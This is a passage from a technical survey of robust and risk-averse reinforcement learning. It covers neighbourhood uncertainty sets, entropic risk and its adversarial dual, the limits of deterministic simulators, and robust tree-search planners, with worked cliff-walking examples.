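and taking the best action in each state doesn't increase the difference. Repeated sweeps therefore lead to the same solution from any starting table. The proof needs N(s) to contain at least one state, which Hwang and Hong ensure by assuming that every state belongs to its own neighbouring set.

N(s) is centred on the agent's current state, whereas local transition noise is centred on the state where the agent would otherwise land. On the frozen lake, the four actions from square 8 lead to squares 4, 8, 9 and 12, which form N(8). When the player moves right, local transition noise can put them on square 5, 8, 10 or 13. Only square 8 is in both lists. N(8) includes hole 12, which this noise can't reach, and leaves out hole 5, which it can. The noisy kernel P_ε is therefore outside the uncertainty set, and the robust value no longer guarantees a minimum return.

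All actions in a state therefore also share the same worst-case term. As with ring slip, this term can change the actions' ranking only indirectly, by lowering the value of squares beside the cliff.

Moving the minimum to the landing state solves both problems:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_u P(u | s, a) [ (1 − R)V(u) + R min_w V(w) ]

where w ranges over the landing state u and its neighbourhood B(u). The contraction argument carries over unchanged. The corresponding uncertainty set contains P_ε for every noise rate up to R, and it also contains every disturbance that favours some neighbours over others. If D is now the largest drop from a state's noise-free optimal value to that of its worst neighbour, protection lowers the best value by at most γRD/(1 − γ). The cost is that the planner has to know B(u), whereas it can read N(s) off the simulator.

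### ARQ-Learning and the pessimistic agent

Hwang and Hong's learning algorithm for small problems, ARQ-Learning, builds the neighbouring sets from experience:

1. Start with a table of action values and an empty list of neighbours for every state.
2. Let the agent act in the simulator. After each move from s to s′, store the transition in a memory and add s′ to the list for s.
3. Draw a stored transition (s, a, r, s′). Look up V(s′), the value of the best action in s′, and the lowest value among the listed neighbours of s.
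4. Move Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ(1 − R)V(s′) + γR × (the lowest listed value), and repeat from step 2.

Hwang and Hong prove that, with a suitable α, every entry of the table is within η of the correct robust value with high probability after T steps, provided that T is at least of the order of

(1/μ) × [ 1/((1 − γ)^5 η²) + t/(1 − γ) ]

up to logarithmic factors. Here μ is the smallest share of time that the agent spends on any pair of state and action, and t measures how long it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. The bound has the same order as the known ones for ordinary and robust Q-learning, so the extra protection doesn't slow learning down in this sense. It is useful for comparing algorithms but not for predicting training times. At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, the first fraction alone is ten billion.

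The theorem also assumes that the list for each state contains its worst neighbour. An agent learns that a cliff is next to a square only by stepping off during training. In a small grid, exploration eventually finds the worst neighbours, but the lists cannot include a state that the simulator never produces.

In a large or continuous state space, the agent can't store the neighbouring set N(s) for every state. Hwang and Hong instead train a second learner, the pessimistic agent, to collect as little reward as possible. At every step it starts from the main agent's current state, chooses its own action and reaches some state x′. The main agent then uses V(x′) in place of the minimum of V over N(s). Since x′ comes from the simulator, it is always in N(s), even if the pessimistic agent is badly trained.

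The two agents have to share their starting states because harmful actions tend to end episodes early. A pessimist acting alone would keep crashing and visit little of the state space. Sharing requires a simulator that can run two actions from the same state.

The pessimist looks for states from which a hostile agent could do the most damage, whereas the equation uses the state with the lowest value for the main agent. A car near a ravine may be safe with the main agent driving, even though the pessimist could easily drive it over the edge. In a random simulator, x′ is also only one draw from the possible outcomes of the pessimist's action, so it may not be the worst of them.

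Hwang and Hong combine the pessimist with three existing algorithms. PRQ-Learning extends Q-learning, PR-DQN extends DQN, and PR-DDPG extends DDPG, a neural-network method for continuous actions such as motor torques.

### What the experiments found

Hwang and Hong trained agents in an undisturbed simulator and tested them in a disturbed one. In some tests, the agent took a random action with a certain probability. In others, physical parameters differed from those in training. For each algorithm and task, they trained five agents and ran each through 100 test episodes.

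The grid tests, CliffWalking and FrozenLake without slipping, used only random actions. ARQ-Learning and PRQ-Learning coped with them, but ordinary Q-learning and Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning did not. In CliffWalking, the Q-learning agent walked directly above the cliff, while the two new methods learned a route further away. The discount equivalence would suggest that robust Q-learning fails here, since a shorter horizon gives an agent no reason to leave the edge.

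These tests suit the new set particularly well. A random action always leads to a member of N(s), so the disturbed kernel lies inside the uncertainty set whenever R is at least the probability of a random action. Neither test moved the agent off the square where it landed, so the results do not show how the method handles local transition noise.

The larger tests covered classic-control tasks, which are small physics problems, and simulated walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hwang and Hong report that their method earned higher rewards than the benchmark methods only "for some cases" of disturbed actions or parameters. Without any disturbance, the standard algorithms could do better, as expected when the nominal model is correct. Hwang and Hong knew of no deep-learning versions of Wang and Zou's method, so they built their own to use as benchmarks. These versions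 learned poorly, and a weak implementation may have contributed to that.

Training two agents takes longer. The total training times, in hours, were:

| Robot task | DDPG | PR-DDPG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3.2 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Hopper | 4.7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.0 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

Hwang and Hong suggest that training the two agents in parallel would reduce the difference.

Hwang and Hong also replaced the trained pessimist with one that picks a neighbouring state uniformly at random, to imitate a pessimist that had learned nothing. PR-DDPG performed about as well with it. They take this as evidence that their set is stable, because even a poorly chosen neighbour is still plausible.

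Another explanation is that the agent is simply training on a noisy model. With a random neighbour, the worst-case term becomes an average, and the robust Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one for a kernel with random local noise. If this works as well as assuming the worst case, most of the benefit may come from including local disturbances in the model at all. The tests with random actions favour this explanation, since they contain the kind of noise that the random pessimist imitates.

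### Neighbours that the simulator leaves out

Hwang and Hong argue that transitions the simulator rules out are likely to be impossible in reality too. This is reasonable for transitions blocked by a wall, but often wrong for those caused by a disturbance. If the simulator has no wind, N(s) omits any state that a drone can reach only with the help of a gust. The drone then has no protection against such gusts, even though they are the example that motivated the set.

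Other recent uncertainty sets depend on similar lists. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026), each state-action pair has a list of successors, and the adversary can only redistribute probability among them. If a user copies the lists from a simulator without noise, each contains a single state, so the adversary can't change anything and the robust planner is equivalent to an ordinary one. Adding the neighbourhood of the landing state to each list gives a local uncertainty set. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) instead lists the states that an action can't reach. Omitting a state from this list is safer than omitting one from a list of successors, because it makes the planner more cautious instead of less.

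A Wasserstein set limits the adversary by distance instead of by a list. It contains every row that the adversary can produce by moving the nominal row's probability an average distance no greater than a chosen radius. If errors occur with probability ε and move the next state by at most δ, a radius of εδ is large enough to include them.

A limit on the average distance still permits long jumps if they are rare enough. With a radius of 0.01 squares, the adversary can move 1% of the probability by one square or 0.5% by two. It can therefore push the agent off the cliff from the second row with a probability of 0.5% per step. If each of the 12 steps carries this risk, the detour has an expected penalty of 17.5, compared with 12.1 when displacements can't exceed one square. The edge route has an expected penalty of 19.1, so the detour is still better, but by a smaller margin. A fixed neighbourhood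 is therefore suitable when the maximum length of a disturbance is known, and a Wasserstein set when it isn't. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) develops a training method for Wasserstein sets in problems with a fixed number of steps.

### Bad luck at every step

Rectangularity lets the adversary choose the worst direction separately in each state. Many real disturbances have a single cause, so they can't take the worst direction in every state. Suppose a route passes five squares with a cliff to the south and then five with a cliff to the north. A steady wind pushes the robot either north or south, in an unknown direction, and displaces it in 1% of its steps. Either way, the wind endangers only half of the route, and the robot falls with a probability of 4.9%. A rectangular adversary can make the wind push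 south during the first half and north during the second, which raises the probability to 9.6%.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) also warns that sa-rectangular sets can produce overly conservative policies, and describes two weaker assumptions, s-rectangularity and r-rectangularity. Under r-rectangularity, all transition rows are built from a small number of shared factors, so a disturbance such as wind can affect many states together. Neither assumption is a special case of the other, and the robust value can still be computed efficiently under both. Grand-Clément's notes also cover "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how often the kernel may deviate from the nominal one.

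With an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. An example adapted from *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows why. An agent chooses once between actions A and B, then reaches either a good state, with a return of 1, or a bad state, with a return of −1. Action A leads to the good state with a probability of 50.5% and action B with a probability of 50%. Under the nominal model, A is therefore the better choice, with an expected return of 0.01.

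If an adversary lowers A's chance by one percentage point, A's expected return is −0.01. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B gets −0.005, so the nominal policy now does worse than random play. Dong and colleagues conclude that a policy that ignores uncertainty can fail under even the slightest perturbation. The ranking does change that easily, but the loss here is only 0.005, and a large loss requires a large perturbation.

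The example also depends on the adversary targeting only A. Under an sa-rectangular set, the adversary could also lower B's chance by one percentage point. The expected returns would then be −0.01 for A and −0.02 for B, so the nominal choice would still be best. Choosing at random helps only when the adversary has a limited budget for both actions together and must commit it before the agent chooses. The adversary then gains most by attacking the action the agent is more likely to choose, and a coin toss makes both equally likely.

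Local transition noise with one unknown noise rate is a simpler case of linked errors. The possible kernels P_ε form a line from the lowest plausible rate to the highest. This set isn't rectangular, because the rate must be the same in every state. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that sets estimated jointly from data are usually non-rectangular and fall outside standard robust dynamic programming. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all possible sets. On a line, the planner can evaluate a given policy at a few dozen noise rates and take the lowest result. In the cliff example with C = 100, the agent then stays on the edge row as long as the highest plausible rate is below 0.85%. If an adversary also chooses the neighbour, the agent leaves that row at 0.21%.

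### Choosing the size of the set

Robust algorithms usually take R as given. Wang and Zou assume that the user knows it. Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) make the same assumption in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where they use a language model to supply starting values for robust Q-learning in perturbed mazes. They note that a larger R generally makes the values more conservative. Their experiments measure how quickly the algorithm converges for a given R, so they do not help a user choose R.

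Data can provide an upper limit on the disturbance. Grand-Clément gives the guarantee that if a set estimated from data contains the real transition kernel with at least 95% probability, the robust policy earns at least its robust value, also with at least 95% probability. This holds because the robust value is the policy's lowest return over the set, so it can exceed the real return only if the real kernel lies outside the set.

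Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves without a displacement. A noise rate above 0.3% would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so 0.3% is a 95% upper limit. A planner that sets R = 0.3% and takes the minimum over the landing neighbourhood chooses the detour at the cliff, because 0.3% exceeds its threshold of 0.21%. It would need about 1,400 moves without a displacement before it could choose the edge route. A planner that assumes the displacements are random can choose the edge route after 1,000 moves, because 0.3% is well below its threshold of 0.85%.

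The guarantee depends on the neighbourhood as well as the rate. If a displacement can move the robot two squares but the set allows only one, no value of R makes up for the missing states, because raising R only adds weight to the neighbours already in the set. The tests therefore have to record how far each displacement moves the robot, and 1,000 moves without any displacement contain no information about that distance.

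A user can also vary R and see when the policy changes. At the cliff, the worst-neighbour policy is the same for every R between 0.21% and 1%, so estimating R more precisely within that range would not change the agent's route. Near the threshold, the user weighs a two-step detour against the risk of a directed disturbance. Risk-averse planning is a compromise for such cases because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes without assuming that the worst neighbour always occurs.

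## Risk-averse planning as protection against model error

A risk-averse planner gives up some expected return to avoid very bad outcomes. Its caution can help when its model is wrong, even though it uses that model to predict those outcomes. For many risk measures, planning cautiously under one transition kernel is mathematically equivalent to protecting against an adversary who alters that kernel. The adversary can change only the probabilities of outcomes that the model already includes, so risk aversion gives no protection when the model is deterministic.

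### Entropic risk

Suppose a move leads to the next state s′ with probability p(s′), and that state has the value V(s′). Instead of the expected value, a planner can use the entropic risk measure:

ρ_β(V) = −(1/β) log Σ_s′ p(s′) e^(−βV(s′))

The exponential gives extra weight to low values, and β sets how much. ρ_β approaches the expected value as β approaches 0, and the lowest value with positive probability as β grows. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the planner's choices as multiplying β by ten.

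The measure also has a second form, called its dual:

ρ_β(V) = min over q of [ Σ_s′ q(s′)V(s′) + (1/β) KL(q‖p) ]

KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q(s′) log(q(s′)/p(s′)) over all next states. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. An adversary picks q to minimise the expected value plus a penalty for departing from p. The worst q is proportional to p(s′)e^(−βV(s′)), which *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes as a tilt towards low-value next states.

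For example, a move that leads to a value of 10 with probability 99% and −90 with probability 1% has an expected value of 9. With β = 0.02, the first formula gives 6.9. In the dual, the adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome to 6.9%, which lowers the expected value to 3.05. Adding the penalty of 3.85 gives 6.9 again.

| β | Entropic value | Adversary's probability of the bad outcome |
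|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 9.0 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 6.9 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | −8.1 | 60% |

For small β, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) approximates the measure by the expected value minus β/2 times the variance. With β = 0.02, this gives 8.0, while the measure itself is 6.9, so the approximation understates the effect of rare, large losses.

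The dual gives a guarantee for a wrong model. Since ρ_β is a minimum over all q, the expected value under any real distribution q is at least

ρ_β(V) − KL(q‖p)/β

If the bad outcome really has a probability of 2%, the divergence is 0.0039. With β = 0.01, the guaranteed value is 7.9 and the actual value is 8.

At the cliff, risk aversion lowers the noise rate at which the planner switches to the detour. With C = 100 and the correct noise rate in the model, the threshold falls from 0.85% to 0.51% for β = 0.01 and to 0.28% for β = 0.02. For β = 0.05 it is 0.035%, lower than the 0.21% of a planner that assumes the worst neighbour. A risk-averse planner can be more cautious than the worst-neighbour planner because the entropic adversary can raise the noise rate as well as choose the direction.

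### A penalty or a fixed limit

A planner can also limit the adversary's divergence to a fixed κ, with no penalty below that limit. The worst expected value is then the maximum of ρ_β(V) − κ/β over all β. In the example, κ = 0.077 allows the same 6.9% probability of the bad outcome as β = 0.02.

A risk parameter β chosen to match an uncertainty set for one row of transition probabilities matches it for that row only. *InFlow* (2026), which applies entropic risk to seasonal energy storage, points out that a fixed β sets the size of the penalty, not the size of the uncertainty set. With β = 0.02, the adversary multiplies the odds of a bad outcome relative to a good one by about 7.4 if the bad outcome is worse by 100, but by only 1.02 if it is worse by 1. A fixed β therefore makes the planner cautious where outcomes differ greatly and nearly risk-neutral where they differ little. *Unifying Entropy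 Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) notes that the planner must solve an additional optimisation problem to find the β that matches a chosen limit on the uncertainty set.

### What the equivalence requires

Zhang and colleagues, in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the dual from one move to a whole decision process. In a soft robust decision process, the adversary may use any kernel but incurs a penalty at every step for departing from the nominal one. In a risk-sensitive process there is no adversary, and the planner solves

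V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γρ(P(· | s, a), V) ]

where ρ is a risk measure such as ρ_β. Their theorem states that the two processes have the same values, both for the best policy and for any fixed stationary policy. It needs several premises.

The process has finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

The risk measure must be monotone, so improving every outcome cannot lower it. Adding a constant to every outcome must add the same constant to the measure. Together, these conditions make each sweep of value iteration a contraction.

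The measure must also be concave, which means that averaging two sets of outcomes state by state gives a risk-adjusted value at least as high as the average of their separate risk-adjusted values. Concavity guarantees that the measure has a dual form, and the adversary's penalty must come from that dual. For entropic risk, the penalty is KL/β. A penalty of zero inside an uncertainty set and infinity outside it gives an ordinary robust decision process.

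The proof again assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary can choose a new row of transition probabilities for every state, action and time step. With one step left, the dual representation shows that the adversary's minimum equals the risk measure. The proof then extends this result to earlier steps one at a time, and discounting makes the effect of the distant future vanish. Some optimal policy is deterministic, and some worst-case kernel is the same at every step.

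The planner has to apply the risk measure to the next value at each step, rather than once to the total return. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 5% level is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. With a noise rate of 1%, about 2.5% of attempts along the cliff edge end in a fall, so if CVaR is applied to the total return, falls make up about half of the outcomes it averages. If CVaR is applied at each step, it allows the adversary to multiply the fall probability at that step by 20, from 0.25% to 5%. Over ten steps, the agent then falls in about 40% of attempts.

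Grand-Clément shows that CVaR of the total return also corresponds to a robust problem, in which the adversary has a single budget for the whole trajectory. The worst transition then depends on the history, the uncertainty set isn't rectangular, and the problem is typically hard to solve. Applying the measure at each step restores rectangularity, but the result can then depend on when rewards arrive, not only on the distribution of their total. Under fairly general assumptions, the only measures that avoid this dependence on timing are entropic risk and its two limits, the expected value and the worst possible outcome.

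Even entropic risk loses this property with discounting. A discounted step-by-step value satisfies γ^t ρ_β(V) = ρ_(β/γ^t)(γ^t V), so the planner is more averse to a discounted loss the later the loss occurs. At γ = 0.99 and t = 100, this aversion is 2.7 times as large as at the start. A planner that applies ρ_β to the total discounted return uses the same β throughout. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between robustness and the exponential of the total return holds for finite undiscounted problems but not in their setting.

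### The ring under a perturbed kernel

In Zhang and colleagues' ring experiment, where the agent can miss its destination by one state, increasing either the noise or β moved the agent to safer zones. At 2% noise, raising β from 1 to 2 gave the policy the same three resting states as at 30% noise with β = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues then tested each policy against errors in the transition kernel by computing its lowest expected return over all kernels whose rows were within a divergence κ of the nominal rows. At a noise rate of 2%, the nominal chance of missing to a given side is 1%, and κ = 0.3 allows that chance to rise to about 16%.

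For large κ, the risk-sensitive policies had higher worst-case returns than the policy that maximised expected return. They were about as robust as policies optimised for a fixed κ, and sometimes more robust when the actual perturbation was much larger than the one assumed in training. Policies with a larger β did worse when κ was small and better when it was large. Zhang and colleagues call β the "penalty magnitude", but the penalty is proportional to 1/β, so a larger β makes the adversary stronger and the policy more cautious.

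At κ = 0, policies are compared by their expected returns under the nominal kernel, so no cautious policy can beat the one that maximises them. Caution starts to help once the bad outcomes are likely enough. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 8 instead of the earlier gamble between 10 and −90. A planner with β = 0.02 takes the 8, because it values the gamble at 6.9. Compared with the gamble, this choice loses 1 on average if the bad outcome has a probability of 1%, breaks even at 2%, and gains 3 at 5%.

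The test uses the same divergence as the adversary's penalty, so no perturbed kernel moves the agent two states from its destination. The test supports using entropic risk when the noise rate is wrong or the noise favours one side, but it does not cover errors that the model leaves out.

The exponential also makes learning harder. Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns the average of e^(−βV(s′)) from stored transitions, because this average is easier to estimate from samples than its logarithm. In a 100-state ring, the algorithm's advantage over the risk-neutral policy grew with β, but training became less stable. Their error bound contains the factor e^(β/(1−γ))/β, which is about 270 at γ = 0.99 and β = 0.01, and about 10^43 at β = 1. They recommend a β of about the same size as 1 − γ, and do not know whether the exponential factor is unavoidable.

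### A limit on the probability of a bad return

The guarantees so far concern expected values. Noorani and colleagues also bound the probability of a bad return. Let R be the return of a whole trajectory, R_max an upper limit on it, and J its entropic value under the nominal model. If the real distribution over trajectories is within a divergence κ of the nominal one, then

P(R ≤ ξ) ≤ (R_max − J + κ/β) / (R_max − ξ)

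for any threshold ξ below R_max. By the dual, the real expected return is at least J − κ/β. The shortfall R_max − R is never negative and therefore averages at most R_max − J + κ/β. Markov's inequality then limits how often it can reach R_max − ξ.

In the two-outcome example, R_max is 10 and ξ is −90. With β = 0.01 and a real probability of 2%, the limit is 2.1%, so it is almost exact. Noorani and colleagues state the result for the policy with the highest J. The argument works for any policy, but maximising J gives the lowest limit. For longer tasks, κ must cover the divergence accumulated over the whole trajectory, which loosens the limit.

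### Outcomes with zero probability in the model

If p(s′) is zero and q(s′) is positive, the ratio q(s′)/p(s′) is infinite, and so is the divergence. The adversary therefore can't use an outcome that the model rules out. In a deterministic model, each move has only one possible next state, and the entropic value is

−(1/β) log e^(−βV(s′)) = V(s′)

With a noise-free model, the parameter β cancels, so at the cliff the planner chooses the edge however risk-averse it is. The guarantee for a wrong model doesn't help either, because the real system can fall and the model gives that fall zero probability, which makes the divergence between them infinite.

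A fixed limit on the divergence fails in the same way, because the uncertainty set then contains only the model's own row, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes. CVaR also fails, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. More generally, a measure that depends only on the distribution of outcomes under the model assigns no risk to an outcome that the model treats as certain.

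This limits what experiments with deterministic simulators can show about the theory. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral agent's performance dropped markedly when the length changed, and they report that risk-sensitive training made the policies more robust. The physics of this task is deterministic, so a pole of another length produces motions that have zero probability in the training simulator. The divergence is therefore infinite, and their bound does not apply. The improvement must have another cause, such as the effect of the exponential on learning from random starts and random actions.

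The same problem can go undetected when a planner estimates its model from data. If a fall has a probability of 0.25%, there is a 37% chance that 400 trials include none, in which case the estimated model gives falls zero probability. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proves that once κ reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the model, the adversary can choose any outcome that the model allows. For p_min = 0.25%, this happens at κ of about 6, and raising κ further adds no protection. The planner then needs on the order of 1/p_min samples per state and action, or 400 here, up to logarithmic factors.

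### Adding noise to the model first

The simplest repair is to add a small amount of local transition noise to the model before applying the risk measure. At the cliff, a planner that assumes only 0.01% noise takes the detour once β exceeds about 0.066, whereas a planner that assumes no noise never takes it, however large β is.

The assumed noise rate does not have to be accurate, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the error. If the real rate is 1% and the assumed rate is 0.1%, the divergence per step is about 0.014. If the assumed rate is one in a million, the divergence is still only 0.08. But the neighbourhood has to include every displacement that can occur.

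In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) use a similar repair for simulated robots. They point out that a deterministic simulator cannot produce samples from the tilted distribution, so they draw next states from several simulators with different physical parameters and give low-value states more weight. A neural network sets the strength of the tilt for each state. They report that their method performs better under unfamiliar dynamics than other robust methods. The simulators cover errors such as a wrong mass, but they include a random displacement only if one of the parameter settings produces it.

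### Distances that allow new outcomes

The other repair is to measure distance differently. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, compare four kinds of uncertainty sets. Total variation and Wasserstein sets can include outcomes that the model rules out. Sets based on the KL or chi-square divergence cannot. (The chi-square divergence is the sum of (q − p)²/p over all outcomes.)

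Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii need not describe comparable errors. The table shows how far a radius of 0.01 lets the adversary raise the probability of a single bad outcome:

| Probability in the model | Total variation | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.38% | 0.11% |
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The KL set protects most against outcomes that are already fairly likely under the model, and not at all against outcomes that have zero probability under it.

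Reversing the order of the KL divergence also allows outcomes that have zero probability under the model, unless the set explicitly excludes them. For a deterministic move, KL(p‖q) is −log q(s′), so a limit of κ only requires the predicted state to keep a probability of at least e^(−κ), and the adversary can assign the remaining probability to any other states.

However, a total variation set is identical to R-contamination for a deterministic move, so it doesn't make a planner leave the cliff edge. The table gives the expected penalty of each route for C = 100, with a noise-free model except where stated:

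| Uncertainty set | Edge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, any radius | 10 | 12 | Edge |
| Total variation, radius 0.01 | 19.1 | 22.7 | Edge |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.01 squares | 19.1 | 17.5 | Detour |
| KL, radius 0.027, after adding 0.1% local noise | 19.1 | 12.1 | Detour |

With the added noise, the KL set gives the same penalties as an adversary that redirects 1% of the probability to the worst neighbour. The local noise determines which states the adversary can shift probability to, and the radius of the KL set limits how much it can shift.

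## Tree search with an inaccurate simulator

Value iteration and its robust versions compute a value for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. A tree-search planner chooses an action only for the current state. It simulates many possible futures from that state, takes the action with the best results, observes the next state and searches again. The planner needs only a simulator, but any error in the simulator carries over into the planner's estimates. Sampling also adds error, because a limited number of simulations can miss rare outcomes.

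### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a simple form of tree search with a performance guarantee. The user sets the number of samples per action, m, and the depth of the tree, H. The planner then follows these steps:

1. From the current state, query the simulator m times for each action.
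2. Do the same from every next state that the simulator returns, until the tree is H moves deep. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0 or a rough estimate.
3. Work back up the tree. An action's value is its reward plus γ times the average value of its m next states, and a state's value is that of its best action.
4. Take the best action at the top, observe the real next state and start again.

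In symbols, with d moves left and sampled next states s₁ to s_m,

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (1/m) × [V_(d−1)(s₁) + … + V_(d−1)(s_m)],  V_d(s) = max_a Q_d(s, a)

With four actions, m = 50 and H = 3, the bottom level of the tree has (4 × 50)³ = 8 million states. This number does not depend on how many states the problem has. Kearns and colleagues prove that, for any desired accuracy, some choice of m and H gives a policy within that accuracy of optimal from every state. Fifty samples are too few to describe a distribution over a million next states, but they can estimate the average value of the next state well, and step 3 uses only that average.

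The m and H given by the theorem are far too large for practical use. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, a state's value can reach 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 then requires a depth H of 79 and an m of about 57 billion samples per action. Kearns and colleagues also prove that, for any planner with only a simulator, the number of queries must grow exponentially with H in the worst case. In their example, a single reward is hidden at a random leaf of a binary tree, and any planner needs on the order of 2^H queries to find it.

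In some problems, the planner can greatly shrink the tree by merging branches that reach the same state at the same depth. On a grid with a four-square neighbourhood, one move and one displacement carry the agent at most two squares, so the agent can reach at most 85 squares in three moves. Merging then reduces the bottom level from 8 million entries to at most 85.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling gives every action the same number of samples, however bad the action turns out to be. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, runs more simulations of the actions that have done best so far. Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, describe it as a loop of four steps: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. When outcomes are random, the loop works as follows:

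1. Selection: move down the existing tree from the current state. In each state, choose the action with the highest score (given below) and draw a next state from the simulator.
2. Expansion: on reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Simulation: continue from there with a simple policy, such as random moves, and record the return.
4. Backpropagation: include this return in the average of every action along the path.

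The usual score, known as UCT, is

average return of a + c √(ln N / N_a)

where N is the number of visits to the state, N_a is the number of times the planner has tried action a there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c = √2 and the planner has visited a state 40 times. An action with an average of 0.6 after 30 tries scores 1.10, and an action with an average of 0.5 after 10 tries scores 1.36, so the planner tries the second action again. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the most tries.

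### Rare outcomes that the samples miss

Even when the simulator models the noise correctly, the planner may sample only outcomes that a noise-free model would also produce. At a noise rate of 1%, the probability that 50 samples of an action include no displacements is 0.99^50, or 61%. With 10 samples, the probability is 90%.

Dangerous displacements are rarer still. On the edge row of the cliff example, one displacement in four ends in a fall, so 50 samples of a move contain no fall 88% of the time. If they contain one fall, the estimated fall probability is 2%, eight times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many searches, but in any single search it is much too low or much too high.

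These errors can change the route. Suppose a planner simulates 50 attempts along the edge, with a fall penalty of 100, and is given the detour's true cost of 12. If at most one attempt ends in a fall, the estimated cost of the edge is 12 or less. At a noise rate of 2%, this happens in 29% of searches, although the edge really costs 2.7 more than the detour. At 1%, it happens in 65% of searches, but the edge costs only 0.36 more. At 0.5%, the edge is the better route, but 13% of searches contain two or more falls, which makes the detour look better.

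At a noise rate of 1%, the planner needs 299 samples of a move to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one displacement, and 1,197 to have the same chance of seeing at least one fall from the edge. In sparse sampling, every increase in m multiplies the size of the tree at each level.

*Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes rare events with large negative rewards as very challenging for methods such as MCTS. One remedy is importance sampling, which draws rare outcomes more often and gives each one less weight. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) adds it to DESPOT, a planner for robots that cannot observe their state exactly, and reports better performance when critical events are rare.

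At the cliff, for example, the planner could displace the agent in half of its samples instead of 1%. It would then multiply the results of displaced samples by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and those of the others by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, which keeps the average correct. An eighth of the samples would end in a fall, and the chance of seeing no falls in 50 samples would be only 0.13%. If the neighbourhood is small, the planner can also list every neighbour as a separate branch with its exact probability, which removes the sampling error for that move.

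Both remedies require a model that includes the noise. If the simulator leaves it out, no number of samples will reveal it.

### UA-MCTS and moves with uncertain outcomes

UA-MCTS, by Kohankhaki and colleagues, was an early tree search method for inaccurate models. It learns the squared difference between the predicted and real next states for each move, then explores moves with large errors less often and gives their results less weight.

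UA-MCTS was tested on deterministic arcade games whose rules had been changed. In Space Invaders, the change disabled the player's gun in five of ten positions. Out of a possible 24 points, standard MCTS averaged 18.4 when its model had the new rules and 16.3 when it had the old ones. UA-MCTS averaged 23.8 when it had the old rules and the exact size of each error in the model.

A wrong model cannot beat a correct one if the search is thorough, so standard MCTS, which ran only ten iterations per move, must have searched too little to use the correct model well. Kohankhaki and colleagues explain that the positions with large model errors were also bad positions, because the player could not shoot there. UA-MCTS avoided them because of the model errors, and avoiding them improved its play.

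This coincidence would not occur with local transition noise. If ε and the neighbourhood are the same everywhere, the average squared error is about the same beside a cliff as on open ground, so nothing would lead the method to avoid the cliff.

### Robust Sparse Sampling

Robust Sparse Sampling (RSS), by Shazman and colleagues, plans against an adversary that can change each transition row by a total variation distance of up to ρ. It builds the same tree as sparse sampling and changes only the average in step 3.

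The method assumes a fail state, which the agent can never leave and which pays nothing, while all other rewards are zero or positive. The adversary does the most harm by taking a share ρ of the probability from the best next states and sending it to the fail state. The planner therefore sorts the m sampled values, replaces the highest ρm of them with 0 and takes the average:

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (1/m) × (the sum of the lowest (1 − ρ)m sampled values)

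With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the planner drops the five best values, adds the other 45 and divides by 50. Shazman and colleagues write this as a minimisation over a threshold, which gives the same result. Without a fail state, the planner would need the lowest value among all states.

Sorting adds little to the computation needed for sparse sampling, which still grows exponentially with H. According to the theorem, suitable values of m and H bring the policy within any chosen η of the best robust value. But the terms at the end of the printed proof add up to η/(1 − γ) instead of η, so the estimates would have to be more accurate by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The formula's value for m also grows with 1/ρ² and becomes infinite as ρ approaches 0. This must be an artefact of the proof, since ordinary sparse sampling handles ρ = 0.

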